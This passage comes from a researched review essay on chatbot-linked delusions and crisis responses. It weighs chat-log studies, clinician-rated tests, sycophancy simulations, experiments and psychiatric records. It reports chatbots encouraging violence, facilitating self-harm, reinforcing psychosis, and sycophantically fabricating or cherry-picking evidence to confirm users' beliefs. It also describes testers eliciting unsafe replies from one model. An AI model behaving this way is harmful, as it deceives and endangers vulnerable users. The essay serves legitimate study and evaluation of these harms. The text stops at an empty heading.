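For violence, this is the opposite of the result after explicit statements. Small wrote that the chatbots encouraged violence at "double the rate at which they discouraged it". That matches the reported figures but applies only to those 82 windows. Both rates also depend on codes for which raters confirmed 3 of 10 messages.

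Most of the messages flagged for encouraging violence did not closely follow an explicit violent statement. The 28 windows with such encouragement contain at most 84 messages, so at least 95 of the 179 flagged messages lie outside them. By the same reasoning, at least 85 of the 106 messages flagged for facilitating self-harm did not closely follow an explicit suicidal statement. Many of these messages may have been flagged by mistake. Others could be replies to hints, or to statements made more than three messages earlier. The codes also deliberately include cases where the chatbot raised the idea of harm without any clear sign that the user intended it.

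If some of these labels are correct, the analysis of crisis statements leaves out cases in which a chatbot suggested violence to someone who had not mentioned it. Such a chatbot may be more dangerous than one that responds badly to a threat.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots often discouraged harm, but argue that "even a small error rate can have tragic and irreversible consequences". They are right, since one reply at the wrong moment could contribute to a death. A company should take a single confirmed case seriously whether the true rate is 3% or 10%. But this argument is not evidence that the 9.9% and 33.3% figures are accurate.

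### What clinicians find when they test chatbots

Tests with simulated users can't reproduce the participants' histories, but they give every chatbot the same situations and can use much more detailed standards. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, language models played ten kinds of user, with different levels of suicide risk and different degrees of openness about it. They held 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 30 with each. Three licensed clinicians then rated every conversation on five aspects of safety:

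- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked about them
- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether the conversation was supportive
- whether the chatbot respected the limits of its role.

Of the 1,350 ratings, 23.9% were "High Potential for Harm" and 30.7% were "Best Practice". Most of the rest went to replies that were flawed but unlikely to cause direct harm. The clinicians agreed well, with a reliability of .77 on a scale that works like kappa. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

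The 23.9% is not directly comparable with the 9.9% in the logs, because a chatbot could receive the worst rating for something it failed to do. The most common serious failure was not asking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. An automated judge, whose ratings closely matched the clinicians', flagged this failure in half of the 90 conversations and information about possible suicide methods in only two.

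None of the chat log study's 28 codes records whether a chatbot asked about suicide or safety, so the study could not detect the most common serious failure in the VERA-MH test. A response that sympathised with a suicidal user and urged them to stay safe would count as good even if the chatbot never asked whether the user was in immediate danger.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the test with 100 simulated users, ten of whom have no suicide risk and are there to check for false alarms. Each conversation starts afresh and lasts at most 30 turns. That makes the test fair and repeatable, but it leaves out the months of shared history that many participants had with their chatbots. In the earlier study, clinicians rated the simulated users' way of communicating as only somewhat realistic, and some remarked that the simulated users tended to repeat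 themselves.

### Avoiding harm is easier than helping

A larger test suggests that recent chatbots are much better at avoiding harmful content than at helping someone through a crisis. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician set out what a good reply should do and how much each element mattered. A panel of three language models scored replies from 25 chatbots.

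The best chatbot met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median chatbot met 71.4%. Reference replies scored 98.7%, but they had been revised by clinicians who could see the criteria, so that score is closer to an upper limit than to what a counsellor would achieve in a live conversation.

The median chatbot scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% on de-escalation (calming the crisis without endorsing harm). Even when chatbots met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards outside help in 35.3% of conversations, though in most of those they still offered some route to human help.

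Scores were also lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). Nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages, far fewer than the participants' logs. Separately, testers tried to elicit unsafe behaviour from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, over about 40 exchanges. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of 20 conversations, including reinforcement of psychosis in ten. Because the testers were looking for failures, these results cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them.

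### What happens when the user refuses help

Current chatbots almost always recommend outside help when a user first mentions suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Each conversation began with a statement developed by clinicians, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to act. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations.

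The scripted user then refused the help up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept offering it. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five available comparisons between consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

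How often a chatbot repeats its recommendation to seek help is a poor measure of care on its own, though. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user from doing so. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the kind of dependence that many participants had developed.

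The 99.7% here and the 56.4% in the logs measure different things, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of progress. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact another person or service. The code in the chat log study requires the chatbot to discourage self-harm explicitly. Its definition does not mention referrals, although the paper's figure caption does, so a reply containing only a crisis-line number might not have counted.

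Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect the reply. The scripted users mentioned suicide at the start of a new conversation, while participants could do so after hundreds of messages of romance or shared fantasy. Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts from the logs for *DelusionEval* and found that the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the excerpts included 350 more earlier messages.

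All three tests cover only suicide and self-harm, so they provide context for the 56.4% and 9.9% figures but no comparison for the finding that chatbots encouraged violence after a third of violent statements.

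## Did the chatbots drive the delusions or follow the users?

The chatbots probably both drove the delusions and followed the users, though the chat logs cannot establish this. According to Mehta and colleagues, users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The higher rate for chatbots doesn't show that they led, because a chatbot usually elaborates on whatever the user has brought up. For example, a user who writes "tell me more" about a cosmic mission endorses nothing in that message, but the chatbot's reply may well count as delusional.

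The analysis by Moore and colleagues reports only which codes occur together or close to each other. When two codes do, one message may have prompted the other, or the subject of the conversation may have brought out both. *Characterizing the spiral* nevertheless lists the study as empirical support for its own theory, the "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, tailors its content to them and validates their ideas. The chatbots in the logs do all three, but they might also have done so with someone whose delusion would have developed anyway.

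### Two accounts of the same cases

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. People give more weight to information that fits what they already think, and chatbots tend to agree and to adapt to the conversation so far. A user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user then states it with more confidence, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that stronger statement. The effect should be greatest in people who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as people with psychosis often do, and in people too isolated to test their ideas on anyone else.

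*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that, in the classic description, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic. A chatbot isn't psychotic, so it cannot be the first person. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it leaves most of Dohnány and colleagues' theory intact, because they say they use "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays.

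The rival account is that the delusions would have arisen anyway and technology supplies their content. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions. They regard the recent cases as a familiar illness in a modern form. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* cites evidence from a recent group of patients that delusions about technology are now common and may be increasing.

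Carlbring and Andersson still accept that chatbots can have an effect, because they think a chatbot's ability to converse makes it easier to collude with a delusion. Hudon and Stip (2025) take a position in between in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. They call chatbots "contextual modifiers" that may affect when psychosis begins or what form it takes, but they make no causal claim. The serious disagreement is therefore about how much difference chatbots make and to which users.

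Cause and effect may also run in both directions over a longer period. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens the illness. In that case, heavy use would come before the worst delusions even though the illness had started first.

Dohnány and colleagues tested their theory on simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user who had not been invited to lunch by colleagues and suspected that this was deliberate. Another copy played the chatbot. The users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

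Across 300 ten-turn conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing the user, paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next one (a coefficient of .374), and the reverse link was slightly stronger (.450). This shows that two language models can make each other's messages more paranoid. It is weak evidence about people, because a language model would tend to continue the conversation it was given. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

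### How Mehta and colleagues measured influence

Mehta and colleagues looked for the same feedback loop in the real chat logs. An experiment that exposed people to months of delusional conversation would be unethical, so they relied on the order of events. If a chatbot's delusional messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict, the chatbot may be influencing the user. Statisticians call this kind of predictive relationship Granger causality, though it can arise without any causal influence.

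The team distinguished four pathways of influence. A chatbot can reinforce the user's belief, and a user can draw the chatbot into mirroring it. Users can also become entrenched in what they have already said, and chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. Each delusional message adds to the influence on both the other party and its own sender, and that influence then fades.

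For a user's message, the model is:

log-odds of a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. The β coefficients set how strongly z₁ and z₂ affect the log-odds. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

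Each store changes by the rule:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + new delusional messages)

A larger λ makes influence fade faster. The half-life, 0.69 / λ, is how many turns it takes for half the influence to disappear, counting only messages from the person or chatbot being influenced. All the stores reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

The table gives the estimates in the October 2026 version of the paper. The fourth column, which is not from the paper, contains each coefficient multiplied by one turn's decay, for reasons explained in the next example.

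| Pathway | Coefficient (95% interval) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the next message | Average influence over all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.55) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 2.57 (−3.16 to 8.31) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| User on self | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.22) | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.24 (1.06 to 1.41) | 2.54 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

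All the figures except the half-lives are in log-odds. An increase of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.65, and an increase of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

### What one delusional reply does

For an average participant, the user's baseline is −2.87. Suppose the chatbot endorses a delusion once in a conversation where nobody has done so before.

1. Log-odds of −2.87 correspond to a probability of about 5.4%. This is the chance that the user's message would have been delusional anyway.
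2. The chatbot's message adds 1 to the store. By the rule above, the store shrinks before it affects anything, and with a λ of 0.87 it shrinks to 0.42.
3. The effect on the user's next message is 1.27 × 0.42, or 0.53. The log-odds rise to −2.34, which is a probability of about 8.8%.
4. If nothing else happens, the effect falls to 0.22 by the user's following message, and the probability to about 6.6%.

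One delusional reply therefore raises the chance of a delusional user message from about 5% to 9%. The model never applies the whole coefficient of 1.27 to any message; if it did, the chance would rise to 17%.

One of the paper's main conclusions is that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. The coefficient for users' influence is indeed larger (2.57 against 1.27), but by the time either can affect the other, the effects are nearly the same size, at 0.59 and 0.53. One turn later, the user's influence has dropped to 0.13 and the chatbot's to 0.22. The evidence that chatbots' influence lasts longer is therefore much better than the evidence that users' influence is stronger.

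The coefficient for users' influence is also very uncertain. Its interval, −3.16 to 8.31, includes zero, although the paper's text says that none of the four intervals does. In the April 2026 version the coefficient was 5.68, more than twice as high, and that figure is best not quoted. Participants differed so much that, according to the statistical model, a delusional message would make a delusional reply *less* likely for about a quarter of people.

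### How the effects build up

The effects add up when delusional messages come close together. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, its influence would level off after raising the user's chance of a delusional message from 5% to about 12%. If the user had also been endorsing the delusion in every message, the chance would be about 74%, with most of the increase coming from the user's own earlier messages.

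The effect of a chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones can build up further. An average chatbot starts with a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. After a long run of delusional replies, the chance that its next reply is also delusional would be about 81%, even if the user had never endorsed the delusion. These figures, like those in the previous paragraph, are calculated from the paper's estimates but do not appear in the paper.

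In the actual logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences on average. It multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven in about a quarter of messages. It also lasted longest. When it was high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 messages, compared with eight for the chatbot's influence on the user and five for the user's influence on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after a person starts it.

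Reinforcing a delusion by staying consistent with earlier replies would be a different problem from sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user's latest message, so it might agree with a user who began to have doubts, whereas a chatbot that stays consistent with itself would go on defending the delusion. The same chatbot can have both tendencies, since the text it continues includes both its earlier replies and the user's messages.

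### Did the chatbots influence the users?

Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model in which users can affect chatbots but chatbots can't affect users. The full model, which allows both, fitted the logs much better, with a chi-squared of 3,008 on 3 degrees of freedom (2,988 in the April version). The three degrees of freedom are the extra numbers the full model estimates for the chatbot's effect on the user: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and how fast it fades.

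A difference that large would almost never arise by chance if the model's assumptions hold. But with more than 180,000 user messages, even a small improvement in prediction produces a very large chi-squared. On average, the full model gave what each user actually did a probability about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the reduced model did, though the differences were larger just after a delusional reply. The chi-squared measures how confident one can be that the pathway improves prediction, but it is a poor measure of how much chatbots changed people's minds.

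The subject of the conversation is probably the biggest obstacle to showing that one kind of message causes another. Two kinds of message can seem linked merely because both are common in the same conversations, a problem that also affects the original study's window analysis.

The model reduces this problem by including the user's own recent messages, but these only partly indicate the subject, so the chatbot's messages would still improve the prediction. The model also gives each participant a separate baseline, but not each conversation. Many of the logs mix ordinary requests with delusional conversations, so differences between conversations could alone produce some of the apparent influence along all four pathways. The chatbot's influence on itself is especially suspect, because a long conversation on one subject would look much the same as a chatbot staying consistent with itself. Giving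 each conversation its own baseline would be a useful check.

Errors in the labels could have a similar effect. Human raters confirmed 75% of the chatbot messages and 67% of the user messages that the annotator model had flagged as delusional. If the model misses a user's delusional message, the chatbot's reply may be the only remaining sign that the user was delusional at that point. The analysis could then treat the chatbot as the source of a belief the user already held.

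The labels are also not independent of one another, because the annotator model labeled each message using the three before it as context. A user's message "Yes, exactly, let's do it" could count as endorsing a delusion if it follows a chatbot's claim that the two of them have discovered time travel, but not if it follows a recipe. Using context is sensible, but it means that a delusional reply can directly change the label on the user's next message. Most of the chatbot's estimated influence on the user also extends only about three messages.

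The human raters saw the same context, so their agreement with the model does not rule this out. The team could relabel a sample of messages without the context and see how much of the influence remained. Some drop would be expected, because a reply like "Yes, exactly" is an endorsement that can't be recognized without context, but a large drop would be worrying.

The analysis also covers only 19 participants. Their many thousands of messages allow precise estimates of how their own conversations unfolded, but it is very uncertain whether other people's would unfold the same way. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes or a wrongly specified model could produce their results, and that the results are not definitive evidence of causal influence. The analysis does count against the most extreme version of the rival account, in which the chatbot's replies have no connection with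 what users go on to write.

### How a perfect reasoner could spiral

It would be easier to believe that chatbots drive delusions if there were a clear mechanism. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe one that needs no illness and no faulty reasoning. Their imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their mind by exactly the amount that the evidence justifies. The user wants to know whether some claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

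1. The user states an opinion, at random but in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence would best support the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
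4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. An undecided user who says that vaccines are dangerous and gets a sycophantic reply becomes 60% sure of it. This makes them more likely to say so again, and a second sycophantic reply takes them to 69%. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12, the user is more than 99% sure. The chatbot only ever supports the user's latest opinion, so it has no aim of persuading anyone.

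Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of a falsehood. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended up certain of the falsehood. The other half became certain of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way at the start.

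In the model, a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also produced some delusional spirals, but fewer than a sycophantic one. Sycophancy therefore added harm beyond that of false information alone.

The team then tried two remedies. The first, stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence, reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to present. A single piece of evidence supports the falsehood 40% of the time, but when there are two pieces, at least one supports it 64% of the time. A chatbot that always picks the piece that fits the user's view better can therefore mislead the user without saying anything false.

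The other remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, leaving them to judge how often from its replies. Warned users spiralled much less often than unwarned ones, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and they stopped trusting the chatbot. Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk either. Among warned users, selective truths caused even more spirals than inventions, probably because they were harder to detect.

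The argument is valid, but it depends on some unrealistic assumptions. Over 100 rounds, the user learns about the question only from the chatbot, and never asks a friend, looks anything up or runs a test. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but an ordinary person who showed the conversation to a sceptical friend could do better.

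The simulated users also start at 50%, whereas few people think there is an even chance that they have discovered time travel. Someone who gave it one chance in a million would need about 46 more reports for it than against it, instead of 12. At first, they would also express disbelief almost every time, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree. According to Chandra and colleagues, spirals are less common when users start out more confident of the truth, but the pattern is the same. The model therefore explains how a suspicion grows better than it explains how a wildly improbable idea takes hold.

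Its chatbot also has no tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies, and that tendency was the largest influence Mehta and colleagues found. A feedback loop is possible in both studies, but they differ on what mainly keeps it going.

### Experiments on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. The participants had to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers, and the first was 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people's first guess in such tasks is narrower, such as "goes up by 2". In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their current guess, rated how sure they were, and got another sequence that followed the rule.

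The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1:

| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
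| Default behaviour, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who got random sequences. Their confidence also rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. When a person guesses "goes up by 2" and is shown 8, 10, 12, it feels like confirmation, but they have learned almost nothing because the sequence also fits the real rule.

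Batista and Griffiths prove that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever the user already believes, users on average get no closer to the truth, but each becomes surer of their own guess. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation with a fully sycophantic chatbot, users likewise ended up certain but as evenly divided as they were at the start.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so this is causal evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can leave people wrong and confident. The causes are less clear than the paper's title suggests. The default chatbot may have just continued the obvious pattern, which doesn't require a tendency to please users. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% and 14.1%) was not statistically significant. Participants also had little reason to care about the answer, and half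 finished the whole study in under five and a half minutes.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial measured a belief closer to those in the chat logs. By the end, people assigned to a warmer chatbot rated AI as slightly more likely to be conscious. Neither experiment produced a delusion, and ethical concerns make it unlikely that researchers will try to. But the results make it hard to argue that chatbots have no influence on what people believe.

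### What clinicians have seen

Medical records, by contrast, cover people who really were ill, but nobody assigned those patients to a chatbot at random. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of an American medical centre for patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened because of chatbot use. They sorted the 28 patients they found by the role the chatbot had played.

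In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot was an "amplifier" that worsened symptoms the patient already had. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it was a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted none of these categories. Twenty-five of the patients had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

This favours a middle position, in which chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one. It cannot rule out that the illness would have taken the same course without a chatbot, because the researchers chose patients who had got worse while using one. They also assigned no patients to a fourth category, "coauthor", the role most like a delusional spiral. That may mean little, because they worked from clinicians' notes, and a clinician who has not read the conversations could hardly identify that role.

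The timing is also suggestive, since clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was known for sycophancy but that their study cannot establish causation.

Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode to a substance he had taken, but a chatbot had also appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. The patient in Pierre and colleagues' case was taking a stimulant and had barely slept.

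A chatbot might do serious harm in such cases without having started the delusion. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher on a measure of delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychotic symptoms. The patients were more preoccupied and distressed by their ideas, and believed them more firmly. A chatbot that will always return to the subject could plausibly increase preoccupation and conviction, and so turn an odd but harmless idea into an illness.

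Bergson and colleagues' most striking result fits this possibility. Among patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. People may be especially easy to influence while their beliefs are still forming. But someone in early psychosis may also turn to a chatbot because strange things have begun to seem true and they want an explanation.

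## How common is this kind of harm?

No one has a reliable estimate of how many people chatbots have harmed in this way. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 630,000 people if ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Researchers who studied psychiatric records found delusions or psychosis linked to chatbots in roughly one patient in 5,000 in Denmark and one in 8,000 in the United States. OpenAI counted signs of illness whatever their cause, and the researchers could count only what clinicians had written down.

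The 19 chat logs can't show how common this kind of harm is, because Moore and colleagues studied only people who reported it. They could have collected the same 19 logs whether a thousand or a million other people had similar experiences.

### Signs of illness in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of three kinds of problem occurred in real use. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to these signs and had outside clinicians review its definitions.

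| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 900 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 0.03% |

The numbers of people are not OpenAI's. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, cite 900 million as the number of weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026. For psychosis or mania, the calculation is:

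1. 0.07% is 7 in 10,000, or 0.0007.
2. 0.0007 × 900,000,000 = 630,000 people in a week.

According to Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI's chief executive had put the number of weekly users at 800 million shortly before the company published the percentages. That gives 560,000 people. The higher figure assumes the percentage stayed the same as ChatGPT and its users changed. The three rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs.

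The figures are for a single week. The total for a year could be anywhere from 630,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 33 million, if a different 630,000 did each week.

False alarms could make up much of the estimate. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some of them to avoid missing too many real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one user in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a system flags every such user but also wrongly flags 6 in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 0.07% of users, and six out of seven flags would be wrong. OpenAI doesn't give its error rates, and it warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

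The estimate probably also misses people like some of the 19 participants. The 0.07% figure covers only possible "mental health emergencies", and OpenAI's guide treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania. The figure might therefore leave out someone who calmly believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel.

Even if the 0.07% figure is accurate, it is not a rate of harm, because some people with psychosis or mania will use ChatGPT, and OpenAI would detect their symptoms even if the chatbot had no effect on them or helped them. To find out whether ChatGPT makes psychosis more common, researchers would need to know how often similar people develop it without using a chatbot.

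### Cases in psychiatric records

Two studies searched the records of large psychiatric services. The Danish one, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, covered everyone who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region over almost three years. The American one, by Bergson and colleagues, used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The American figures here come from Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), and the details of the method come from a Russian report by Лищук, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026).

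| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in psychiatric or mental health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Patients with any apparent harm from chatbots | 38 (0.070%) | Not counted |
| Patients with delusions or psychosis linked to chatbots | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish figure of 0.070% is a share of psychiatric patients over nearly three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of ChatGPT users in a week, so the match is a coincidence.

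The Danish team searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers judged which of these described possible harm. Besides the 11 patients with delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harmed, and five had eating disorders. The remaining 16 had problems such as mania, compulsions or anxiety.

In the same notes, staff described apparently constructive chatbot use by 32 patients, such as learning about an illness, talking through problems or relieving loneliness. Another 20 patients used chatbots for practical tasks. Like the cases of harm, these are impressions from notes, so they cannot show that chatbots did more good than harm.

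At Vanderbilt, the researchers searched records of about 578,000 visits for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That left 73 people, whom they sorted into three groups:

- 28 whose symptoms had apparently worsened through chatbot use, which the study calls AI psychosis
- 17 who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

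Some of the 28 patients in the last group may have used chatbots without anyone noting it. If all of them had, and it had made them worse, the number of cases would double to 56, still only 0.026% of patients. But people can also develop delusions about AI without talking to a chatbot, as some of these patients may have.

The denominator of 215,712 includes everyone who received mental health care, and most of them presumably had no psychotic disorder. The rate would be higher among patients with psychosis. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, for example, it would be about 0.26% instead of 0.013%.

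The widely reported 61% is the share of the 28 AI psychosis patients who were in their first psychotic episode (17 people), not the share of first episodes that involve AI. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%.

### What the records miss

Neither service routinely asked patients about chatbots, so a case was counted only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. Patients may also mention using a chatbot without saying what they tell it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' use of language models. A clinician who hears only that a patient uses ChatGPT has little reason to suspect that it is encouraging a delusion.

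A German study gives some idea of how much chatbot use goes unrecorded. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30.1%) said they had. In the Danish notes, staff mentioned a chatbot for only 0.23% of patients.

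The German share is about 130 times as high. Chatbots had become more popular by the time of the German study, and the patients were different, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap. The Danish records may not understate harm by the same factor, because clinicians are more likely to write about chatbot use that seems to be causing trouble.

Records can also overcount harm, because a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for a relapse that would have happened anyway. Aarhus University reports that notes describing potentially harmful use became more frequent over time, and calls the recorded cases "only the tip of the iceberg". The increase could reflect more harm, but more chatbot use or more attentive staff would also produce it.

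### Help and harm among patients who were asked

The German patients rated chatbots fairly positively overall, with an average of 59 out of 100, but 82 of the 121 who had used one during what they considered a personal crisis did not find it helpful.

The questionnaire had no separate answer for harm, which is different from "not helpful". In the written comments, some patients described using chatbots to calm panic attacks or find professional help, and one had wanted someone to talk to while planning a suicide attempt. Four used them to count calories or lose weight, which could contribute to an eating disorder.

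The survey provides little evidence about delusions, because only five of the 812 patients had a psychotic disorder. Two of those five had used a chatbot for their mental health. A similar survey in a clinic for early psychosis would be more informative.

### People who report harm themselves

Other reports come from outside the clinic. The Human Line Project, the support group that referred most of the 19 participants, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 of them, 95 from people writing about themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

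Pairs of clinicians read the accounts and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 (55.1%). In 50 of those, the chatbot had apparently validated the person's beliefs. Isolation was the most common consequence, mentioned in 57% of all the accounts. A lost job was mentioned in 17%, and four accounts described a death by suicide.

The 55.1% is a share of people who chose to report harm, so it does not measure how many chatbot users become delusional. Morrin and colleagues state that their data should not be used to estimate prevalence or establish cause. Nobody verified the accounts, and the raters agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions (a kappa of .52). Some of the 19 participants may also be among the 185, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

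The reports suggest that Moore and colleagues missed other kinds of harm by selecting only cases with delusions. In 83 of the reports, the raters found no clear evidence of a delusion.

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) covers a paper from the autumn that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and self-harm, and also to short-term reductions in loneliness. The paper draws on existing studies, so it does not add a new group of patients to the evidence.

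### Coincidence

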